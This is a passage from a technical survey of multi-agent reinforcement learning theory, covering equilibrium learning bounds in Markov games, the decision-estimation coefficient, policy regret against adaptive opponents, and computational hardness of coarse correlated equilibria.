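3. From these data, player i estimates the value V̄ᵢ(πᵢ) of every policy in Πᵢ against the others' current policies. It then multiplies the probability of each πᵢ by exp(η·V̄ᵢ(πᵢ)) and rescales.

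The output picks a round at random and has every player draw a policy from its distribution in that round. Because the other players' policies stay fixed during exploration, the Bellman-Eluder dimension dᵢ only has to be small for each player's single-agent problem. Completeness must hold for functions in Fᵢ and policies in the chosen classes, whereas the linear version of AVLPR requires it for arbitrary next-step functions. The number of episodes is about

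H⁶·(d₁ + … + dₘ)·log²( Σᵢ |Πᵢ||Fᵢ| )/ε⁴.

One factor of 1/ε² comes from the number of rounds and the other from the exploration within each round. The formula leaves out computing time, which can be very large because the algorithm updates a probability for every policy in Πᵢ.

Linear quadratic games, a standard model in control theory, show the benefit. The state is a vector that changes linearly with the players' actions, plus noise, and the rewards are quadratic. If every player's action is a linear function of the state, each marginal Q-function is quadratic and stays quadratic after one backward step. DOPMD therefore applies, with dᵢ on the order of the square of the number of state and action coordinates. AVLPR probably does not apply, because adding its bonus makes the function non-quadratic.

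In return, DOPMD guarantees only a policy-class-restricted CCE, in which no player can gain by switching to another policy in Πᵢ. In a linear quadratic game, for example, the guarantee does not cover deviations to nonlinear policies. Zhang and colleagues' definition in the first section has the same limitation.

Enlarging Πᵢ to include every Markov policy does not fully solve this. The output draws policies at the start of an episode and keeps them to the end, so a player that remembers earlier steps can work out what the others drew. For example, suppose a game has a single state and ten steps, player 1 earns 1 whenever its action matches player 2's, and player 2 always earns nothing. Player 2 tosses a coin once and plays either heads or tails for the whole episode. Player 1 tosses a new coin at every step and earns 5 on average. Every Markov deviation also earns 5 on average, because it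 cannot use what happened earlier, so the restricted gap is zero. But a player 1 that remembers whether it matched at the first step can match at the other nine, earning 9.5 on average.

Wang and colleagues prove that the difference can be at least H/4, a quarter of the largest possible total reward, for every horizon H above 2. VLPR and AVLPR avoid this particular problem by returning a Markov policy that draws any shared randomness afresh at each step, so a deviating player learns nothing from the past beyond what is in the current state.

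## Upper and lower bounds for any class of games

Most of the bounds so far apply to one algorithm and one kind of function class, and few have a matching lower bound. Foster and colleagues use a single quantity, the multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), to bound how many samples are necessary and sufficient for any class of games. The DEC extends a 2021 measure for a single agent. Its upper and lower bounds on the achievable equilibrium gap differ by roughly a square, leaving aside the difficulty of estimating the model. Foster and colleagues also prove that no measure of a broad kind can give tighter bounds.

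The learner knows a class M of models that contains the true one. In each of T rounds, it chooses a joint policy π for all m players and observes the result. In a Markov game, a round is an episode and the result is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. Each player's total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium gap is the sum of the players' gains from deviating. The framework does not require completeness. It covers NE, CE and CCE by changing only which joint policies and deviations it allows.

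### The decision-estimation coefficient

The DEC measures how different two models look to the learner by the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over outcomes o, this is

D²(P, Q) = Σₒ ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )².

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is about 0.01 between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.01 = 100 tosses.

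Write f(π) for the distribution of what the learner observes when it plays π in model f, and gap_f(π) for the equilibrium gap of π in that model. For a reference model f₀ and a scale τ > 0,

dec(τ, f₀) = min over p, q of max over f in M of E[ gap_f(π) ] with π drawn from p,

where the maximum includes only models f that satisfy

E[ D²( f(π), f₀(π) ) ] ≤ τ² with π drawn from q.

The formula describes a contest between the learner and an adversary. The learner chooses an exploration distribution q, from which it draws the policies it plays to gather data, and an output distribution p, from which it draws its final answer. The adversary then picks the model in which that answer is worst, but the Hellinger constraint limits it to models that are hard to distinguish from f₀ using data gathered under q. Because p and q are separate, the learner may explore with policies that would be bad final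 answers. The DEC of the class, dec(τ), is the largest value of the formula over all reference models f₀, including mixtures of models in M.

Suppose one player has A actions. Each action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one unknown action, which does so with probability 1/2 + Δ. However the learner chooses p and q, some action has probability at most 2/A under both, and the adversary makes that action the better one. The exploration data then differ from those of a reference model with equal rewards by roughly Δ²/A on average, so the constraint allows a Δ of about τ√A. The learner usually outputs a different action and loses about Δ, so dec(τ) is about τ√A.

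### An upper bound from estimation

The upper bound comes from an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Use all the data so far to estimate the model, and call the estimate fₜ.
2. Solve the min-max problem above with fₜ as the reference model. This gives distributions pₜ and qₜ.
3. Draw a policy from qₜ, play it for one round and add the result to the data.

At the end, the algorithm picks one of the rounds at random and draws its answer from that round's pₜ.

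For a finite class, there is an estimator whose squared Hellinger errors under the distributions qₜ add up to at most 2·log(|M|/δ) over all T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. The average error per round is then about log|M|/T. In a typical round the true model therefore satisfies the constraint at scale √(log|M|/T), so it is among the models that the adversary could have picked. This gives, up to constants and logarithms,

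equilibrium gap ≤ dec( √(log|M|/T) ).

The algorithm was designed for a single agent, but it also works for games because its analysis doesn't rely on the agent seeing its own reward.

### A lower bound from a fixed-point equation

The lower bound applies to any algorithm. When the algorithm runs for T rounds on a reference model f₀, its average exploration defines a distribution q, and its final answers define a distribution p. By the definition of the DEC, the class contains a model f that is nearly indistinguishable from f₀ under q, but in which p has an expected gap of at least dec(τ, f₀).

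Now run the same algorithm on f. The records of all T rounds differ from those under f₀ by a squared Hellinger distance of at most about τ²·T, and the distribution of the final answer cannot differ by more than the records do. If this difference is small compared with the DEC, the algorithm must also do badly in f. A gap can be as large as m, so the condition is

τ²·m·T ≤ dec(τ)/8,

apart from a logarithmic factor on the left. Let τ be the largest scale that satisfies it. Then for every algorithm, the class contains a model in which the expected gap is at least dec(τ)/6. Because τ appears on both sides, finding this scale means solving a fixed-point equation.

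Keeping τ²·T below a small constant would not be enough, because an expected gap of 0.01 can come from a gap of 1 in one run out of a hundred, and a small change in the data could prevent those rare failures. For a single agent that observes its rewards, a sharper argument works at a scale of about 1/√T. The upper and lower bounds then agree except for log|M| and smaller logarithmic factors.

### Two players with ten actions each

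Suppose two players with A₁ and A₂ actions play a one-step game, each reward is 0 or 1, and the learner wants a CCE. The DEC is then about τ·√(A₁ + A₂).

For the upper bound, setting τ = √(log|M|/T) gives a gap of about √((A₁ + A₂)·log|M|/T). For the class of all such games, log|M| is about A₁·A₂, so a gap of ε takes at most about (A₁ + A₂)·A₁·A₂/ε² rounds. A refinement explained below replaces log|M| with a logarithm of the number of actions, which reduces the bound to (A₁ + A₂)/ε², up to that logarithm.

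For the lower bound, the fixed-point equation is roughly τ²·T = τ·√(A₁ + A₂). Its solution is τ = √(A₁ + A₂)/T, and at that τ the DEC equals (A₁ + A₂)/T. Any algorithm therefore needs at least about (A₁ + A₂)/ε rounds.

| Bound | Formula | Rounds for ten actions each and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| General upper bound | (A₁ + A₂)·A₁·A₂/ε² | 20,000,000 |
| Refined upper bound | (A₁ + A₂)/ε² | 200,000 |
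| General lower bound | (A₁ + A₂)/ε | 2,000 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The refined upper bound is optimal for this game, so the general lower bound is too small by a factor of 1/ε, or 100.

Foster and colleagues show that in most cases the difference between the upper and lower bounds is at most quadratic. If u is the upper bound on the gap after T rounds and l is the lower bound, then u is at most about √(m²·log|M|·l). The difference can be smaller for classes that are harder to learn. For instance, if the DEC shrinks only at the rate √τ, the upper bound is of order 1/ε⁴ rounds and the lower bound is of order 1/ε³.

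### Games as one-agent problems with hidden rewards

The lower bound is weaker for games because the learner never observes the equilibrium gap it is trying to minimize. When it plays a joint policy, it sees what each player earned but not what a player could have earned by deviating. We can therefore describe any game as a single-agent problem in which the agent chooses π and its reward, which it never observes, is minus the equilibrium gap. This description preserves both the DEC and the smallest gap achievable after T rounds.

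The converse is less obvious, because players in a game do observe their rewards. Foster and colleagues prove it by turning any one-agent problem with hidden rewards into a two-player zero-sum game. Player 1 chooses a decision σ of the original problem. Player 2 chooses a number from 0 to V, and the unknown model includes a secret number v between 1 and V. The rules are:

- If player 2 chooses 0, both players earn nothing, and the learner sees what the original problem would have shown for σ.
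- If player 2 chooses a wrong number, it pays 1 to player 1, and the learner sees nothing else.
- If player 2 chooses v, player 1 pays it the shortfall of σ, which is how much less σ earns than the best decision.

Suppose player 2 chooses 0. If σ is the best decision, neither player can gain by deviating. If σ has a shortfall of 0.2, player 2 could gain 0.2 by switching to v. The equilibrium gap therefore equals the hidden shortfall. The learner can observe the shortfall directly only by finding v. If V is a million, 1,000 blind attempts have a 0.1% chance of finding v, yet the secret number adds only about 14 to log|M|.

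Finding equilibria is thus at least as hard as learning with hidden rewards. Learning with hidden rewards includes a version of partial monitoring, a family of problems in which the feedback may reveal little about the loss.

### Why the quadratic gap remains

When rewards are hidden, two classes can need very different amounts of data even though a measure such as the DEC does not distinguish them. Suppose a learner must choose one of N decisions. One is bad and has a loss of 1, while the others have a loss of 0. In each round, the learner sees either a blank or the number of one decision, regardless of its choice. In the first class, the number of the bad decision never appears, and every other number appears with the same small probability. In the second class, the bad number also appears, but half as often as each of the others.

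The costs are the same in both classes, and the distances can be made equal too. If a good number appears with probability δ, the squared Hellinger distance between any two models is 2δ in the first class and about 0.17·δ in the second, so numbers must appear almost twelve times as often in the second class for the distances to match.

Let N be 100 and T be 10,000, and suppose about nine numbers appear over the T rounds in the first class. Any number that appears there is safe, so the learner can choose the first one it sees. It can fail only if every round is blank, which has a probability of about 0.01%, and it then guesses the bad decision. In the second class, about 107 numbers appear, roughly one for each decision. The first number to appear is bad with a probability of about 0.5%, compared with 1% for a blind guess. Repeated appearances would be stronger evidence, but collecting many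 of them takes far more rounds.

For the Hellinger distance, Foster and colleagues prove that the first class has an expected loss of at most 1/T after T rounds, while the second has a loss of order 1/√T. The construction from the previous subsection turns the two classes into two-player zero-sum games with the same property. By the paper's summary, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε rounds for the first class and 1/ε² for the second, even though the classes have the same rewards and pairwise distances, and log|M| is small for both.

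A formula that uses only rewards and pairwise distances gives the same value for both classes, so it must be wrong by a large factor for at least one of them. The distance measures how much two distributions differ but not whether a single observation can rule out a decision. The theorem also covers other common divergences, including Kullback-Leibler and χ², though the proven difference is smaller for χ². The theorem therefore rules out several variants of the DEC.

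The theorem does not directly cover the DEC defined above, because the DEC's reference model can be a mixture, and its value then depends on more than pairwise distances. For this DEC, the paper gives two other examples. In both, the DEC is proportional to τ up to logarithms. The first is an ordinary one-agent problem with several actions, where the best achievable gap is of order 1/√T. The second combines copies of the hidden-reward problem at many sizes, and its best achievable gap is of order (log T)/T. So neither the general upper bound nor the general lower bound can be improved for all classes by changing the scale at which the DEC is evaluated.

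The results do not exclude the generalized information ratio, a measure that Lattimore introduced in 2022. Foster and colleagues doubt that it would be tight for large classes, because its known bounds are loose by a factor polynomial in the number of decisions.

### From one agent to many by a fixed point

To use the bounds, one must calculate the DEC. For many games this reduces to known one-agent results. The reduction uses the offset DEC, which makes the adversary pay for distance instead of limiting it:

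odec(γ, f₀) = min over p of max over f in M of E[ gap_f(π) − γ·D²( f(π), f₀(π) ) ], with π drawn from p.

Here one distribution serves for both exploration and output. If the offset DEC is nonnegative, dec(τ, f₀) ≤ odec(γ, f₀) + γτ² for every γ > 0.

Let Mᵢ be the class of all one-agent problems that player i can face when the others keep to fixed policies, over every model in M and every choice of those policies. With odec(γ) again denoting the largest value over reference models, the theorem for Nash equilibria is

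odec(γ) ≤ odec₁(γ/m) + … + odecₘ(γ/m),

where odecᵢ is the offset DEC of Mᵢ.

In the proof, each player should use the distribution that minimizes its own one-agent DEC, but this choice is circular because the distribution depends on what the other players do. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used in the classic proof that Nash equilibria exist, shows that all players can use such distributions at the same time.

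In a one-step game, each one-agent problem has an offset DEC of at most Aᵢ/γ. The sum is then m·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/γ, and choosing the best γ gives

dec(τ) ≤ 2τ·√( m·(A₁ + … + Aₘ) ).

For ten players with five actions each, this is about 45·τ, although the game has almost ten million joint actions. The difficulty of exploring, as the DEC measures it, does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The curse of multiagency in the upper bound comes from the log|M| term, which reflects the difficulty of estimating the whole game.

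The sum of the one-agent DECs can also be far too large. Suppose every player has an extra action, "stay out", and everyone earns nothing if any player chooses it. With two or more players, all of them staying out is always an equilibrium, because no single player can change the result. The learner therefore needs no data, and the multi-agent DEC is zero. But the class Mᵢ still includes problems in which the others take part and player i must find its best action, so the one-agent DECs are positive.

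The theorem assumes that players can mix their decisions freely and that each observation reveals the decisions drawn. Markov games need a separate version. If players could mix entire policies, the others' mixtures would turn each player's one-agent problem into a mixture of MDPs, which can be exponentially hard to learn even with few states. Foster and colleagues therefore restrict players to Markov policies. They evaluate the one-agent coefficients at γ/(C·m·H·log H) for some constant C, and the bound gains an extra term of order m·H·log H/γ.

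This version allows only reference models that belong to the class itself. In the algorithm above, the estimate serves as the reference model, so the estimator must always return a single game from the class and never a mixture. Such an estimator exists for tabular games because the learner can estimate the transitions of each step separately. The result is a bound of about

H⁴·S³·A·J/ε² episodes

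for all three equilibria, where J is again the number of joint actions and A the largest number of actions of any player. Liu and colleagues' earlier bound for tabular games becomes H²·S²·J/ε² when the total reward is at most 1, so the general method is worse by a factor of H²·S·A. The general lower bound for these games is about H·S·A/(m·ε) episodes.

### Replacing the size of the model class

A learner does not have to identify the game to find a CCE or CE. It only has to make sure that no deviation gains much, and there are far fewer deviations than games. For these two equilibria, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose equilibrium gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most of order

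m · min over γ of { odec(γ) of the convexified class + (γ/T)·log( m·D/δ ) },

where D is the largest number of deviations available to any player. The convexified class, or convex hull, contains all the models in M and every mixture of them. In a mixture, chance picks a new model from M in every round.

For a CCE of a one-step game, a player can deviate to any of its actions or not at all. With five actions, log D is log 6, or about 1.8. In contrast, log|M| for ten such players is about 225 million if each payoff takes one of ten levels. Convexifying costs nothing here, because a mixture of games with arbitrary payoffs is again such a game. The bound becomes

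m³·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² rounds,

which is polynomial in the number of players. For a CE, a player with A actions can replace its recommendations in Aᴬ ways. The logarithm of this number is A·log A, and the bound becomes m⁴·A²/ε².

The separate bandit algorithms from an earlier section do better in this simple case. When the gap is the sum of all players' gains, they need about m²·A/ε² rounds to find a CCE, a factor of m² fewer than the general theorem. But the theorem also applies to games with structured payoffs. Suppose each player's action is a vector of d numbers, and the player's payoff is a concave function of that vector and does not change too abruptly. Each player then has infinitely many actions, and log|M| is exponential in d even when the class is reduced to a finite covering. The theorem still gives a CCE after about m⁴·d⁵/ε² rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game of this kind, averaging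 each player's actions under the CCE gives an approximate Nash equilibrium.

For Markov games, log D is also manageable, at about S·H·log A for deterministic Markov policies. The convexified class is the problem, because a mixture of Markov games is generally not a Markov game with the same states and can be exponentially harder to learn than any game in the mixture.

The single agent that makes 30 binary choices and earns 1 for only one sequence again shows why. Each step now has two states, one for agents that have made no mistake and one for all others. The agent does not know which state is which, but the labels are fixed within any single game. There are only 2·2·30 = 120 combinations of step, state and action, and the transitions are deterministic, so the agent can explore everything it can reach in at most 120 episodes.

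Mixing the games means swapping the two labels at random at every step, with new draws in each episode. The label the agent sees then contains no information about its earlier choices. Only the final reward contains any, so the agent again needs about 537 million episodes on average. The true environment is one of the easy games, but the general bound depends on the DEC of the class that includes the mixture. V-learning avoids exponential growth in the number of players without this penalty, but only when the states fit in a table.

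### Where the curse remains

No similar bound can hold for Nash equilibria in general. Foster and colleagues describe a family of games with m players in which each player has only two deviations and the convexified class has an offset DEC of order m/γ. If the bound for CCE and CE also applied to Nash equilibria, polynomially many samples in m would be enough for these games, but the exponential lower bound on payoff queries from an earlier section rules this out, even for a gap equal to a fixed fraction of m.

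A second example is a two-player zero-sum game class, so its difficulty cannot come from the number of players. For a size parameter N, each player has at most about N²/ε² deviations, and the offset DEC of the convexified class is at most ε once γ exceeds a constant. Learning takes at least on the order of √N rounds, even for a constant gap, whereas a bound of the same form would give an ε-approximate equilibrium after about log(N/ε)/ε rounds. With N = 10¹² and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about a million rounds and the other figure is about 300, ignoring constants.

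The construction hides the problem of deciding, from samples, whether a distribution is uniform over N values or over an unknown half of them. The draws look the same in both cases until some value repeats, which usually takes on the order of √N draws. The game adds an error-correcting code and a method for extracting random bits, which keep the DEC of the convexified class small without making this problem easier.

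This example relies on restricting how the players may randomize. If both players of a zero-sum game can mix their actions freely, their marginal strategies in a CCE form a Nash equilibrium, so the bound for CCE also applies to Nash equilibria.

### Refinements since 2023

Later work has refined the general theory behind these bounds. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) notes that the known upper and lower DEC bounds for one agent still differ by a factor of log|M|, and it proves tighter upper bounds for convex classes. These help, for example, in hypothesis selection, where the learner only has to decide which of several groups of models contains the true one, so a bound that grows with the size of the whole class is looser than necessary.

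The lower bound of Foster and colleagues is on the expected gap, which can be the same whether an algorithm has a small gap in every run or a large gap in a few. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) instead bounds the loss that any algorithm must exceed with probability greater than a chosen δ, with explicit dependence on δ. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) derives bounds of this kind without the DEC, using the classical methods of Fano and Le Cam for showing that data cannot separate several hypotheses.

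The 2023 impossibility theorem limits how much such refinements can help for games. A measure that is accurate for every class would need to use more information about the models than their rewards and pairwise distances, for example whether an observation is possible in one model but impossible in another.

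## Uncontrolled opponents and the cost of computing an equilibrium

Most of the bounds so far assume that one designer chooses every player's algorithm, and they ignore the time needed to compute an equilibrium of an estimated game. The single-designer assumption often fails, because a trading program or a driverless car interacts with others that somebody else designed and that may also be learning. For some kinds of equilibrium, the computing time probably grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the game.

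### Two goals against an unknown opponent

A learner that controls only the max player of a zero-sum game can earn at least the value of the game, V⋆, on average against any opponent. Huang and colleagues' algorithm plays the Nash policy of the most optimistic function consistent with the data. Over K episodes, its total shortfall from V⋆ grows only as √K, multiplied by a factor that depends on the minimax Eluder dimension.

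A harder goal is to profit from the opponent's mistakes. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first K/2 games and paper for the rest. The Nash policy earns 0 on average, while playing paper throughout would earn K/2. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, therefore compare the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight:

Regret(K) = max over μ in Φ of Σₖ [ V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ) ].

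Here μₖ and νₖ are the policies that the learner and the opponent play in episode k, and Φ is a chosen set of comparison policies. If Φ contains all Markov policies, it contains a Nash policy, which earns at least V⋆ against every νₖ. A learner with low regret in this sense therefore also achieves the first goal.

Bandit algorithms keep this regret at order √K against any opponent in one-step games, but in Markov games a learner can need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon to do better than guessing.

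### A combination lock in the opponent's memory

The lower bound starts from the earlier one-agent problem in which only one secret sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. The agent now has four actions, and it cannot tell until the end whether it has followed that sequence.

A Markov game seems to rule this out, because all players see the state. Liu and colleagues hide the information in the opponent's memory instead. Each step of the one-agent problem becomes two steps of the game:

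1. The learner chooses an action, and the next state records that action together with the last observation.
2. The opponent chooses an observation, which becomes the next state.

The opponent follows one fixed policy that depends on the history. It chooses "blank" until the last step, and then "win" if the learner has followed the whole sequence. With two observations and four actions, the game has only ten states. But a sequence of 15 actions has as many possibilities as the 30 binary choices in the earlier example, so the learner again needs about 537 million episodes on average.

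The best policy in hindsight plays the secret sequence and earns 1 in every episode. It is Markov because it depends only on the step number. The regret therefore grows in proportion to K until K is of order 2^H, where H is the length of the game. But the Nash value is 0 because a hostile opponent would never choose "win", so a learner that earns nothing still achieves the first goal. The bound holds without any assumption from complexity theory. A better function class would not help, since the game already fits in a small table.

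If the opponent always plays the same Markov policy, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. But the problem becomes hard again if the opponent secretly picks one of just H Markov policies at random in each episode. The regret is then at least of order min{K, 2^H}/H, because the learner never finds out which of H environments it was in.

### Revealed policies and smaller comparison classes

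The lower bound no longer applies if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode and Φ contains only Markov policies. In the combination lock, the learner can read the sequence from the opponent's policy after seeing it once.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues for this setting keeps a probability for every policy in Φ. After each episode, it computes an optimistic value for each of these policies against the revealed νₖ and raises the probabilities of those that would have done well. The regret is of order

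√(H²·K·log|Φ|) + √(H⁴·S²·A·K),

where A is the number of pairs of actions. For deterministic Markov policies, log|Φ| is at most S·H·log A, so the second term dominates up to logarithms. The average regret falls below ε after about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, even if the opponent's policies depend on the history.

If Φ contains every history-dependent policy, log|Φ| is exponential in H, so this bound is useless. A second algorithm handles that case when the opponent uses only N different policies. The best policy in hindsight is a best response to some mixture of those N, so the learner only needs to consider these best responses. This adds √(N·S·A·H³·K) + N·H·√K to the regret, and the learner does not need to know the N policies in advance.

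When Φ is unrestricted and the opponent has exponentially many policies, revealing them to the learner no longer helps. Consider a game with one state and two actions per player, in which the learner earns 1 if the two actions match at the last step. The opponent draws all its actions at random in every episode, so the learner wins half the time. With H = 30 and 1,000 episodes, the opponent's first 29 actions almost certainly differ between any two episodes. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore use those 29 actions to identify the 30th and win all 1,000 games. The learner's regret is about 500, although no learner could have known in advance which action would follow each sequence.

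Computation remains an obstacle even in the easy cases. Suppose the learner knows the game, and the opponent reveals each policy it draws from a known set of about H Markov policies. Liu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can then keep the regret below a polynomial in S, A and H times K^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. They assume that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

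### Opponents that react to the learner

The regret above evaluates μ against the policies the opponent actually played. If the opponent reacts to the learner, a different μ would have faced different policies.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The learner earns 2 if both do, 1 if neither does, 3 if only the opponent does and 0 if only the learner does. The opponent copies the learner's previous choice. A learner that never cooperates earns 1 per round after the first and has no regret, because nothing earns more against an opponent that never cooperates. But always cooperating would have earned 2 per round. Policy regret counts this loss by comparing the learner's earnings with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it.

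Low policy regret requires conditions on the opponent. Limiting its memory to the learner's last few policies is not enough, since the opponent might cooperate with only one policy out of a billion, and the learner doesn't know which. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) therefore adds the condition that the opponent responds consistently, which roughly means that it responds similarly to similar policies. Under these conditions, the policy regret after T episodes is of order √T. The bound grows with the number of states, and the algorithm searches an exponentially large set of policies.

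*Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) removes the restriction to small state spaces. Its learner models how the opponent responds, and achieves the optimal rate of √T for problems that satisfy an Eluder-type condition. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the rate to games with hidden states. If the observations reveal enough about the state, its bound is √(d·T), where d is an Eluder dimension, with a matching lower bound.

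Some smoothness condition is unavoidable. The same paper cites a 2025 counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang in which, without smoothness, the average policy regret does not go to zero even though the opponent has bounded memory and never changes its rule, and the observations are informative.

### When every player learns independently

An arbitrary opponent may be harder to play against than one that is also learning. In one-step games, if every player independently runs a no-regret algorithm, their average play approaches a CCE. Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade proved in 2023 that this does not hold in general for Markov games.

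If each player has low regret against all history-dependent deviations after T episodes, then the mixture that draws one of the T joint policies at random and follows it through the episode is an approximate CCE. This CCE is sparse, meaning that it mixes only T product policies. Foster, Golowich and Kakade show that finding a sparse CCE can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

In outline, the proof has the players repeat a one-step game H times. A deviating player does not know which of the T policies the mediator drew, but it can predict the others' next actions from their earlier ones. With Bayesian updating, its total excess prediction loss is at most log T, however long the episode is. For a million policies and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.014 per step, which keeps the predicted probabilities within about 0.08 of the true ones on average. The deviating player can therefore respond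 almost optimally to the policy in use. If such deviations gain little, at some step one of the T product policies must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game, and an algorithm can find it by checking each one.

Hardness results for Nash equilibria now apply to independent learning. If the players don't know the game, the query lower bound from an earlier section implies that they may need a number of episodes exponential in the number of players, regardless of computing power. If they do know the game, the obstacle is computation. Both results hold even when one designer controls all the players.

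V-learning avoids this problem because the players use a shared seed to draw again at every step, so its output is not a sparse mixture of this kind. It also does not guarantee low regret while the players are learning.

The computational result assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all problems in the class PPAD. A typical problem in this class, the end-of-the-line problem, concerns a directed graph in which each node has at most one predecessor and one successor. Two circuits compute these neighbours, and one node is known to start a path. The task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, but the graph can have exponentially many nodes. Two papers from 2009 showed that computing a Nash equilibrium of a known two-player general-sum game is as hard as this problem. Sample bounds for algorithms that call an equilibrium oracle in every round, such as MAMEX,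 do not count this computation.

### Independent learning in discounted games

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives a positive result that is slower but consistent with these limits. The players all run the same algorithm, share no random numbers, and never see one another's policies or rewards. Their regret is measured against history-dependent deviations.

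After each episode, every player updates its policy at each state and step, using the latest Q-values as a forecast of the next ones. The difficulty is that the states a deviating player would visit depend on the others' policies, which keep changing. The algorithm therefore learns slowly at early steps and faster at later ones, so that the distribution of later states drifts only gradually. If each player sees its exact marginal Q-function after every episode, the equilibrium gap after T episodes is of order

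T^(−3/(3H+1)).

Halving the gap takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H = 1, but about 1,290 times as many when H = 10. This exponential dependence on the horizon is why the result doesn't contradict the 2023 lower bounds.

In a discounted game, play may continue forever, but a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ < 1. The players can therefore ignore everything after about log(2/((1−γ)ε))/log(1/γ) steps. For a fixed γ, this number grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, and the number of episodes becomes quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, roughly (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)). The exponent can still be very large. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the players must plan 51 steps ahead, and the exponent in the bound is about 51.

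If the players see only their own actions and costs, each must estimate its marginal Q-function by repeating the same policy for many episodes. This multiplies the number of episodes by about A·H⁶/(κ·ε³), where A is the largest number of actions any player has. The method also requires every state at every step to occur with probability at least κ whenever all players explore a little. Since these probabilities add up to at most 1 at each step, κ cannot exceed one over the number of states at that step. The bound is therefore useless when there are too many states to tabulate.

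Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that polynomial time is not enough if the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD" holds, meaning that the end-of-the-line problem takes time 2^Ω(n) for circuits of size n. Under this assumption, for every fixed discount factor, there is an error tolerance, shrinking polynomially with the size of the game, at which no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE with polynomially many policies.

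### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-variable clauses. It said that this takes time exponential in n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). By the account of Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms run in time

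2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)).

The hypothesis for PPAD is separate, but the new algorithms refute the version that Yorulmaz and colleagues use. Checking a proposed end of a line takes only a few evaluations of the two circuits, so one can write the search as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the size of the circuits. An algorithm can then find the answer one bit at a time, which solves the end-of-the-line problem in less than 2^Ω(n) time.

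The new algorithms are consistent with a slightly weaker version of the assumption. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses this version, Rubinstein's original 2^Ω̃(n), in which the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a power of log n, and the new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of that size. The weaker version still implies that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with m actions per player, to within a fixed constant error, takes time of roughly m^(log m). The discounted result relies on this bound, so the conclusion of Yorulmaz and colleagues stands if we replace their assumption with the weaker one.

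The other hardness results in this section assume only that some problems in NP or PPAD cannot be solved in polynomial time. The refutation does not affect them, because the new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time. For problems in NP whose lower bounds relied on the old hypothesis, Brunner and colleagues recover many of the bounds, with slightly smaller exponents, by assuming instead that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0.

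### Why stationary equilibria are hard to compute

Linear programming can find a CCE in a known one-step game, and also in a known Markov game with a finite horizon if the policy may depend on the step number. An algorithm can compute a CCE for each state at the last step, use the resulting values to compute the payoffs at the step before, and continue back to the start. In a discounted game, it can do the same after truncating the game to a finite number of steps.

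A stationary policy uses the same rule every time a state recurs, which makes it simpler to store and carry out. But it can't be computed backward, because there is no last step to start from. The value of a state depends on what the players do when they return to it, and what they should do depends on that value.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed in 2022 that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard in discounted games. Their proof uses games where only one player's action matters in each state. A Markov policy cannot coordinate actions across states, and these games leave nothing to coordinate within a state, so every such CCE reduces to a Nash equilibrium. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, note that such hardness results hold even for two players, a constant discount factor and a constant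 error.

These proofs left open whether a stationary CCE is hard to compute in itself, or only when it amounts to a Nash equilibrium. Farina and colleagues study single-controller games, in which both players affect the rewards but only one affects the transitions. They show that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard in these games, even though it need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium. This holds with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor from 1/16 up to 1.

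The proof encodes a circuit in the game, with one state for each variable. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. If the controller almost always plays one action, a second player that often failed to match it could gain by committing to that action, so the CCE condition forces the second player to copy the controller. The controller's choices depend on where the transitions lead, and the proof sets the values of those destinations so that each choice follows the rule of a logic gate. An equilibrium thus gives a valid assignment for the whole circuit, even though the players' actions may remain correlated.

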